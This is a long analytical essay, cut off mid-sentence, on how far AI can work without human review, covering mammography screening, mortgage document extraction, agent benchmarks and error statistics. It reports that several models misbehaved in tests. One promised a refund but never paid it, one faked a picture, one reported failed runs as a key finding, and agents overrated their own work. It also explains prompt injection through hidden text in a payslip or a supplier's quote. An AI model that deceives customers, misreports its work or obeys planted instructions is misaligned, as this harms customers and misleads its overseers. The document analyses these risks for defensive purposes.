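The best evidence on newer software comes from MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. European programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or one that used AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

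If a tenth of the women score 10, the average number of readings falls 45%, from 2 to 1.1. The researchers measured a 44% reduction in reading work.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between a clear screening and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. They had decided in advance that the AI method would pass if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the standard rate. Its rate was an estimated 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed.

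The 12% reduction in the trial could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), but announcements of the result, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presented it as proven.

The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening is stronger. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of the 355 in the standard group (73.8%), with about the same rate of false alarms. But while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm, so the gain in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

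MASAI tested software as a substitute for the second reader, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

The trial also shows how slow feedback is in this field. The first women joined in April 2021, and the researchers published the main result in January 2026.

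### Scans that no radiologist reads

A trial of about 31,000 women in Spain went further. It counted mammograms that the software scored from 1 to 7, roughly 70% of the total, as normal without a radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The method cut reading work by more than 60% and found over 15% more cancers, but it also led to about 14% more women being called back for further tests, as Radiology Business reports in *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Radiologists also read all the mammograms in the usual way for comparison, so no woman depended on the software alone.

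European hospitals can already use software outside a trial to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, does this when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, but it leaves most of the work to people. In a Copenhagen study that AuntMinnie describes, it cleared 120 of the 429 X-rays that radiologists considered normal. Those 120 made up 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

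In a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays, ChestLink flagged 99.8% of the abnormal ones and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones, according to Oxipit, the company that developed the software. That means about 1,700 X-rays, or 18% of the total, didn't need a radiologist, and the software passed about ten abnormal ones as normal. Oxipit says none of the misses was critical.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for software that reports mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. The certification covers only organized screening of the general population, and at least one radiologist must read every mammogram that the software doesn't clear. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that Vara's best-known study tested a different arrangement. According to MedTech Dive, that study, which Vara funded,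 included more than 460,000 women and compared radiologists with AI support to radiologists without it. The study is good evidence that the software helps radiologists, but weaker evidence about what happens when no radiologist reads the mammogram.

| | Scans the software rates as low risk | Other scans |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | one radiologist | two radiologists |
| Spanish trial, AI method | no radiologist | two radiologists |
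| ChestLink | no radiologist | read by radiologists |
| Vara's certified method | no radiologist | at least one radiologist |

Vara says its monitoring system made the certification possible. The system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and switches the site back to full radiologist reading if any of them moves outside set limits. This monitoring protects later patients but doesn't review the mammogram the software has just cleared, so those reports are fully automated, even though EU law requires human oversight of the system as a whole. Vara concedes that screening programs "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". They would first have to change their guidelines, which mostly assume two readers.

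### The dispute over Katz's claim

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, told a panel of hospital executives that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. He wanted software to read breast scans first and radiologists to check the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Vara's certificate permits something close to this arrangement.

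David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, supported Katz, saying that for women who aren't at high risk, a negative result from his network's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. In MASAI, a large trial, 15 to 18 women in every 10,000 developed an interval cancer within two years under either method. Lubarsky's patients may have had a lower risk, but his figure is so much lower than the trial's that it probably depends on a shorter follow-up or a narrower definition of "wrong".

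Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, said that AI-only readings would immediately injure and kill patients. The Spanish trial does not support a claim that broad, at least for screening mammograms, though Suhail was talking about radiology in general. The Doctors Council (2026), a union representing doctors in Katz's hospitals, called on its leaders to "value healers over algorithms".

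Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, argued that the savings would be too small to matter. Radiologists account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, while its projected deficit is $1.2 billion. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI will rescue a hospital's finances, but 1% of that budget is $92 million, and a hospital doesn't ignore a saving because its other costs are larger. The decision should depend on how the saving compares with the harm from the cancers that radiologists would have caught.

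Seth, a radiologist who works for an AI company, raises a better objection. If a hospital removes the radiologist, nobody has clearly agreed to take responsibility for a mistake. The hospital, the doctor who ordered the scan and the software company could each blame the others, and the patient would bear the risk until someone settled the question. The promise by IDx-DR's maker to compensate clinics shows that a contract can assign responsibility in advance, at least for a narrow product.

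### Whether radiology is a counterexample

Radiology does not meet all five conditions, so hospitals' decision to keep people in charge is not strong evidence against those conditions as an explanation. The volume is high and the inputs are partly standardized, but two of the conditions have never held, because a missed cancer can kill someone and may take years to surface. Most screening results can also wait a few days, although a suspected stroke can't.

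The five conditions roughly predict this outcome, but that is only weak evidence for them, because mortgages fail the same two conditions and lenders automated those decisions anyway. The review test again predicts better, because human review helped much more in radiology than in mortgage underwriting. Freddie Mac found that its underwriters' ratings were no better than chance, whereas Mousa cites research in which a second radiologist caught more cancers and slightly reduced false alarms.

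But a reading is worth much more on some scans than on others. Suppose each reading costs $30. In MASAI's standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram and found about 50 cancers per 10,000 women, which comes to $12,000 per cancer ($600,000 / 50). Now suppose software has cleared 10,000 women's mammograms, three of the women have cancer, and a radiologist who read all 10,000 would spot one of those cancers. Finding it would cost $300,000. A hospital with too few radiologists would probably find more cancers if its radiologists spent those hours on the mammograms the software had flagged.

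This is why autonomous software has started with the scans that look most clearly normal. Similarly, in January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. A renewal repeats a decision that a doctor has already made, so there is usually less to get wrong than in a first prescription. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate was probably below 1.2%.

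### A reading and a profession

Even if software took over many readings, hospitals might not need fewer radiologists. A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and sometimes to patients, teaching, and checking whether doctors had ordered the right scan. The study is old, and radiologists who work remotely presumably spend much more of their day reading.

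Demand can also grow when scans become quicker or cheaper. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. After departments went digital, the typical time to report an emergency patient's X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors ordered more scans partly because the wait was shorter. Imaging use per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

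If AI did half of the reading in the hospitals from the 2012 study, it would free 18% of the radiologists' time. The hospitals would still need more radiologists than before if the number of scans then rose by more than 22% (1 / 0.82 = 1.22) and the other work rose in proportion. If AI did all of the reading, the number of scans would have to rise by more than 56%.

Growing demand helps explain why Hinton was wrong about jobs, but it doesn't show whether a person has to look at each scan. It makes human review harder to keep, because radiologists have more scans to read. Katz and Vara both gave some version of this shortage of radiologists' time as a reason to let software work alone. Katz complained that rising demand had made radiologists expensive, and Vara argued that screening programs cannot go on reading every mammogram twice.

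## Do language models remove the need for standardized inputs?

Medical scans are less standardized than they look, which slowed automation in radiology. Language models could reduce that obstacle for documents, because they can read a letter, a scanned page or an email that follows no agreed format. If software no longer needs fixed fields to read a case, the need for standardized inputs, one of the five conditions, may stop limiting what firms can automate, although fixed fields also served other purposes.

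### What a card message does

The request to pay $80 for shoes uses a format based on ISO 8583, the international standard for card messages. It starts with a four-digit code that identifies it as an authorization request. A bitmap, a string of ones and zeros, then shows which numbered fields follow. Field 2 holds the card number, field 4 the amount, field 18 the type of merchant and field 49 the currency. The bank's reply has a two-character code in field 39, such as 00 for "approved" or 51 for "not sufficient funds".

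Very simple software can read a request in this format. The format also lets the bank compare cases, because field 18 means much the same thing in every message. The bank can look up earlier purchases of about $80 at the same type of merchant and see how many were fraudulent. Reference numbers in the message let the bank measure its errors, because if the cardholder disputes the payment three weeks later, the bank can match the dispute to its original decision.

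The format also limits what a sender can say. A thief can request any amount, but can't add a paragraph claiming that the cardholder is traveling and asking the bank to ignore the spending limit. The field for the merchant's name and location holds 40 characters, and the bank's software doesn't follow instructions written there.

Someone or something has to enter each case into standardized fields. In card payments the merchant's terminal does this, but when a customer sends a letter, the firm that receives it has to do it.

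### A payslip from scan to decision

Suppose a mortgage applicant sends a lender a scanned payslip showing regular pay of $3,250, a one-time bonus of $650 and a total of $3,900. The employer pays twice a month, so regular income is $6,500 a month. The lender limits the loan payment and property tax together to 30% of regular monthly income. The payment would be $1,800 and the tax $250, which together are 31.5% of regular income ($2,050 / $6,500), so the application should fail.

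*LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this kind of check, developed at the Canadian bank BMO. Software first straightens the page, identifies the type of document and selects the rules for that type. It then recognizes the characters and rebuilds the layout in a markup similar to HTML, so that each number stays attached to its row and column. If a rule involves arithmetic, a language model writes the formula, an ordinary program calculates the result, and a second model checks that the formula matches the rule. The output is "pass" or "fail", with an explanation.

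An error can enter at any of these steps.

| Step | Possible error | Monthly income | Housing costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | none | $6,500 | 31.5% | fail |
| Read the characters | reads $3,250 as $8,250 | $16,500 | 12.4% | pass |
| Match numbers to fields | takes the $3,900 total as regular pay | $7,800 | 26.3% | pass |
| Interpret the fields | assumes pay comes every two weeks | $7,042 | 29.1% | pass |
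| Apply the rule | leaves out property tax | $6,500 | 27.7% | pass |

Checking the sums printed on the page can catch the misread digit, because $8,250 and $650 do not add up to $3,900. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) applies the same kind of check to government accounts, whose columns must add up to the reported totals. But this check doesn't catch the last two errors, because the software read every number correctly. The wrong pay schedule is especially hard to notice, since $7,042 is a believable income.

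A lender can reduce errors in its rules by handling them separately from the applications. The system in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) extracts rules from the lender's guidelines once, and experts can correct them before the software applies them. An expert who noticed the missing property tax could correct the rule for every later applicant.

Shu and colleagues tested their system on about 1,000 scanned documents from real mortgage applications. Its answers differed from the experts' in 1% of cases for simple extraction, 3% for if-then rules and 28% for rules that took several steps of reasoning. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so a current model would probably make fewer errors. When they gave the model only page images, without the rebuilt layout, errors on the if-then rules rose from 3% to 65%. Much of the system's accuracy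 therefore came from rebuilding the page's layout before the model reasoned about it.

Even tests of mortgage agents may use inputs that are already largely standardized. *MortarBench* (2026) gives agents bank statements as structured lists of transactions, and some questions also include the industry's standard loan application data.

### Accuracy on longer documents

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but only 27.9% on those of more than 50. General-purpose models often stopped before the end of a long list. Other typical errors were inventing a value for a blank field and picking the wrong one of several similar dates. LlamaExtract, a specialized tool, fell only from 96.6% to 94.4%. The researchers work for the company that sells it, so their ranking of products deserves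 less trust than their evidence that systems do worse on longer documents.

A separate benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (February 2026), found that none of the leading models it tested produced valid output for a financial form with 369 fields. Coding agents can handle larger documents because they write programs that work through the pages and check the results.

By November, many tools scored above 95% on the older tests, so the company behind LlamaExtract published a harder one. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 generated documents averaging 26 pages. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted 61% of them without error. The researchers had made the documents harder until few or none of their trial systems could extract them perfectly, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary invoices.

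Coding agents sometimes failed because they ignored definitions that applied only within one document. For example, if a lease defines a "month" as four weeks, a model that assumes a calendar month will miscalculate the rent even if it reads every word correctly.

Errors also compound across the fields of a document, as they do across the steps of a long task. If software gets each field right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will extract 98% of 20-field documents without error, but only 37% of 1,000-field documents.

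### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show whether a model will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and at least three of four people answered it correctly. They wrote close variants of the original questions by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. After they removed ambiguous questions, 136 groups of four remained, or 544 questions.

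The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a group of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly four times. The same five models averaged 86% on that score.

If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 attempts right 61% of the time. The actual score is higher partly because models tend to miss the same questions each time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. A firm can find such errors in advance by testing a model on the firm's own documents.

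Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for any firm that accepts scans. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest tasks, though people found it relatively easy. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A lender might do better to ask for the employer's payroll data instead of a scan, which would mean going back to a standard format.

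In 8% of wrong answers, models also missed a detail that someone had changed and answered the familiar version of the question. This error is worrying in software that reads contracts, because the unusual clause is often the important one.

Models probably fail at easy tasks less often than these results suggest, because the researchers chose questions that some model had gotten wrong. The results don't show that people are more reliable. On a single try, people working without a calculator or other tools got 91% of the final original questions right, below the best models' scores. Nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. But people and models tended to struggle with different kinds of question, so a person who checks a scan may catch errors that a second model would miss.

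### Cases that no one checks

Published automation rates can include a good deal of human work. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) reports a 97% automation rate for a system that processed 955 real business documents, mostly invoices. That rate counts every document that stayed in the system, including the about 15% that went to a reviewer, so the share that nobody checked was probably closer to 82%.

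On a sample of 100 documents, the system got 92.5% entirely right without human corrections and 98.5% with them. The sample is small and Gosmar works for the company that deployed the system, but the figures are enough for a rough version of the review test. Checking a flagged invoice took about 45 seconds, which costs $0.38 at $30 an hour, or just under $0.06 averaged over all invoices. If review prevented errors in 6% of invoices, it cost about $0.94 per error prevented. Such review is worth keeping unless the average wrong invoice costs the firm less than a dollar.

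Selective review works only if the software can identify which cases need it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, studied this problem at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. They had two small models read fields from invoices and order forms and report a confidence level. One model gave an invoice's print date as its issue date, with 94% confidence. Repeating the question often doesn't help, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

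If the bank would accept errors in at most 10% of unreviewed fields, it could skip review for between 0.1% and 7% of fields using the models' own confidence. Jin and colleagues raised this share to between 49% and 72% by adding other evidence, such as whether a second model read the same value and whether the value appeared where that field usually does. For real invoices, the share fell to 28% under a stricter 5% limit. These are shares of fields, and a document with ten fields needs human review if even one of its fields does.

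The most useful evidence was how many similar layouts the system had processed. A supplier's hundredth invoice usually looks like the previous 99, so it is in effect a standardized input, even though nobody agreed on a format.

Insurers still mostly use language models to help people make decisions. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on warranty claims to recommend a remedy from a customer's description, so that claims staff could decide faster. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) leaves for future research the question of when a claim should go to a person. According to Risk & Insurance's *Generative AI in Insurance Claims Faces a Scale Problem*, the consulting firm Bain found that most insurers use generative AI only for specific tasks, such as detecting fraud and summarizing documents. Bain also found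 that insurers that redesigned their whole claims operation around AI halved their processing time for homeowners' claims, but this doesn't show how many claims they settle without a person.

### Instructions inside the document

Card software treats whatever arrives in a field as data. A language model receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's document both as text, and it can't always tell them apart. An outsider can try to exploit this by hiding an instruction in a document, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

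The mortgage applicant might add an instruction to the payslip, in white text on a white background, for the software to record the pay schedule as every two weeks. An underwriter would see an ordinary payslip. If the model followed the instruction, it would put a valid entry in the right field, every sum on the page would still add up, and the application would pass at 29.1%. The lender could catch the lie by comparing the payslip with deposits in the applicant's bank account.

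The danger is greater when the model can act as well as read. A supplier could hide text in a quote that tells a buyer's agent to reject cheaper offers or forward competitors' prices. The buyer can reduce the risk by having one model, with no access to email or payments, read outside documents and fill in fields, and having ordinary code check those fields before anything else happens. This limits what a planted instruction can do, but a false value within the permitted range would still pass the check.

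### What firms still have to standardize

Language models can now do most of the work of making short, clear documents machine-readable. They can also recover facts that a form has no field for. In the caregiver assessment described earlier, a model that read the assessor's notes might have found that the person had lost a foot.

Language models make cases comparable only if the fields they fill in keep the same meaning. ISO 8583 gives banks a shared set of definitions, though card networks adapt some of them. A lender that defines its own fields may end up with records that don't match another lender's. Its own records can also become inconsistent over time. If a new version of the model starts counting bonuses as regular pay, this year's applicants will appear to earn more than last year's.

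A model's error rate is also unknown until someone measures it. People can measure reading errors fairly quickly by comparing a random sample of the model's answers with the original pages. Checking 1,000 payslips at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, but it wouldn't show whether the borrowers will repay.

A fixed format limits what outsiders can say, and language models that accept free text do not replace that limit. Firms can restore part of it by applying the format later. The customer writes freely, a model fills in a short list of fields, and only those fields reach the software that makes the decision. This suits mortgages because lenders have already worked out what they need to know about a borrower. Such a list is much harder to write for an agent negotiating with a new supplier, because the important fact may be one nobody thought to ask about.

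## How AI agents score on the five conditions

A negotiation with a new supplier is hard to reduce to fixed fields, but inputs are only one of the five conditions. The table gives rough judgments of how four agents at a hypothetical glassware firm score. One agent answers complaints and can refund up to $50 per order. Another negotiates a two-year, $200,000 contract for boxes. A research agent spends a month working out whether the firm should make its own glasses, and a shop agent picks the stock, sets the prices and deals with customers.

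| Condition | Refund up to $50 | Supplier contract | Month-long research | Small shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | partly: customers dislike waiting, but can | no: quotes stay valid for days | no: the decision can wait | partly: customers need answers, restocking can wait |
| High volume | yes: about 300 a day | no: about 40 a year | no: about ten a year | partly: many sales, few big choices |
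| Small bounded loss | yes, per refund | no: bad boxes can ruin the goods inside | no: a wrong answer can lead to a bad investment | partly: the shop's account limits spending, not liability |
| Fast outcome feedback | partly: only some errors bring complaints | no: months | no: years, if ever | partly: sales appear daily, lost customers don't |
| Standardized inputs | partly: fixed order record, free-form message | partly: prices fit in fields, odd clauses don't | no: the agent has to find its own | partly: stock and prices fit, requests don't |

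The refund is the closest to a card payment, but its feedback is one-sided, because a customer will complain about a wrongful refusal and probably keep quiet about an undeserved $50. An agent that paid everyone would therefore appear to perform well until someone audited a sample. Even so, if a review costs $3 and an error loses the full $50, the firm can stop reviewing refunds once reviews would prevent errors in fewer than 6% of them ($3 / $50).

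How much the firm could lose on the research project depends on what it does with the answer. A wasted month of computing costs little, but a mistaken recommendation could lead the firm to spend $2 million on a furnace. A director who reads the final report before buying the furnace reviews the purchase, but sees few of the hundreds of choices the agent made.

The examples in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* follow a similar order. Card-fraud decisions are in its highest tier of autonomy, where software blocks anything outside preset rules and nobody approves individual actions. An agent that prepares loan applications is two tiers lower and pauses for approval before it changes any record. The tiers also depend on who takes over when the agent can't continue. A refund agent can stop paying and pass the complaint to staff, but an agent that stops halfway through a negotiation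 may lose the deal.

### Why long tasks vary more

An early choice in a long task can affect everything that follows. Suppose an AI agent runs a shop whose profit moves up or down by about $20 a day by chance. If the days are independent, good and bad ones largely cancel out, and the total for 30 days typically varies by about $110 ($20 × √30). If the agent sets the wrong prices on the first day and this lowers profit by $20 every day, the 30-day total falls by $600.

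Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found this kind of spread in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business it built in 2025. The agent started with $500, paid a daily fee, emailed suppliers, set prices and restocked the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person, but its worst run ended with $476. Agents forgot orders or assumed that deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, and some never recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when the model's memory filled up.

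Later models earned far more. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year in the second version of the test with about $8,000. It was told to do whatever it took to maximize the balance, and it promised a customer a refund but never sent the money. Because the test measures only the bank balance, withholding the refund improved the model's score.

Real customers make the job harder. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. Later, newer models, better tools and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before making an offer eliminated most of the loss-making weeks. But Wall Street Journal reporters who tried a version in their newsroom persuaded it to give away most of its stock,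 including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and many of the customers were trying to trick the agent for fun. Ordinary shoppers would do this less often, though thieves have a stronger motive. The owners were also willing and able to cover the losses, so the experiments show little about what happens when a shop has to pay its debts.

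ORGWorld, a newer test, simulates offices instead of shops. Agents work nine-hour days in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organization's rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

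### Fifty steps at 99%

If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody repairs errors, an agent completes a 50-step task correctly about 60% of the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. This simple multiplication of success rates, also used in the earlier 20-step example, is a common argument against leaving agents alone with long tasks.

Even without an automatic test after each step, agents can notice and fix some of their own errors. If an agent notices a share q of its mistakes and fixes every one it notices, each step leaves an uncorrected error only 1% × (1 − q) of the time.

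| Errors noticed and fixed | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 61% | 13% |
| 50% | 78% | 37% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% |

Noticing and correcting 90% of errors has the same effect as making each step ten times more reliable. But an agent may also change steps that were right and make them wrong. If it corrects 90% of its errors but spoils 0.5% of the correct steps, it completes the 50-step task only about 74% of the time.

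How soon an agent notices an error also matters. If it discovers at step 45 that it misread the brief at step 5, it may have to redo 40 steps, each with its own chance of error.

Multiplying the average success rate across steps can mislead even if the agent never repairs its errors, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a firm's jobs are routine and the agent never makes a mistake on them, while on the other half it gets each step right 98% of the time. Its average across all steps is 99%, which implies that it would complete 13% of its 200-step jobs. It actually completes 51%, because it finishes all the routine jobs and almost none of the others.

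The product can also be too high. If an agent misunderstands the goal, it can carry out every later step perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. The 99% figure would have to account for such misunderstandings, but tests of individual steps usually don't measure them.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurements of how AI agents perform on long tasks come from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is the time a human expert takes on tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, most of which are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length.

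Written as a formula, the fitted curve has roughly this shape:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. If b were 1, that model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 74 minutes (4.9 hours / 4) and 99% on tasks of about three minutes (4.9 hours / 99). METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring 99% horizons accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

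The figures are also falling behind the models. As of early October 2026, METR had not updated its page since May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run without supervision. The people and agents METR tests both start with less background than an employee would have, and the tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Unlike a test suite, the month-long research project is messy and people have to judge it as a whole.

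METR's results for GPT-5 fit the example of easy and hard jobs better than the simple product. The model had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every such task, it would have passed all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

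### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers much more varied work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports a median of 11.5 hours per project. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs uses a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement.

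The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard when the index came out in 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Arguments that assume agents fail nearly all freelance work are therefore out of date.

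In the July results, the agents' success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer. The agents still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. A firm that wants to know whether an agent can do a job should consider what the job involves before considering how many steps it has.

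The July test also used a repair process. A separate "critic" agent opened each file, compared the work with the brief and sent it back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it.

An AI judge was a poor substitute for the human evaluators. The researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tested it on work from two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had accepted every project that people accepted, about 65% of the projects it accepted would have been failures ((17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9). In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The judge could detect this only by opening the crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. The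 judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for choosing an agent than for deciding whether to accept its work.

An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects can save money even if someone has to check every project. The professionals' work was worth about $583 per project. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $150, the spending limit for Fable 5 in July, and a check costs $50. If the client then pays a professional to redo the 58.7% of projects that fail, the average cost is $542 per project ($200 + 0.587 × $583). At July's success rate, the average would have been $691, more than the cost of simply hiring the professional. Because the calculation assumes a check on every project, it doesn't support dropping the check.

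Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are too self-contained for a high score to imply that agents could do a whole job. A freelancer may have to ask the client questions, or may discover halfway through that the brief was wrong. The index also builds in some of the five conditions. Each project has a written brief, an evaluator judges the work promptly, and a bad result wastes only the evaluator's time.

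### An employer tests agents on its own work

To test agents on something closer to a real job, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

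The leading agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure because the work on every task would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it. The agents may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments.

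GPT-6 Astra made an error that would be particularly dangerous in the month-long research project. It ran a pilot experiment on other models with their output limit set too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A director who read only the conclusions would have been misled, with little reason to doubt them. In terms of the repair calculation, the agent had plenty of evidence of its mistake but did not recognize it.

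Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's general capabilities index. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analyzing a data center. The models often relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to doubt that an agent can reliably check its own work.

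Epoch's study is better evidence about open-ended work than a test that a computer can grade, but it covers only one small employer. Its standard is also strict, since employees presumably revise their drafts after a colleague comments. Agents attempted each task only once, so the results can't show whether an agent that succeeded would do so again.

Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. This fits the prediction that delegation will grow first in tasks whose results are easy to check.

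### How many cases a firm needs

The rule of thumb for error-free records, 3/n, comes from a short calculation. If an agent's true error rate is e, it will get n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, a firm therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error. If one error occurs, it needs about 4,700 cases.

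A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence of a low error rate. Barton (2026) gives an example in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*. Mercor, a company that hires experts to evaluate AI, had 12 junior accountants do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They scored 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 was right on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. This is strong evidence that Opus 5 was better than the accountants at these tasks. But 20 successes show only that its error rate on them is probably below 15%, and because the attempts covered just four tasks, they are even weaker evidence of how it would do on others.

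The cases also have to be resolved, meaning that the firm knows whether each decision was right. If it makes v decisions a year and learns each outcome after a delay of D years, showing an error rate below e takes about

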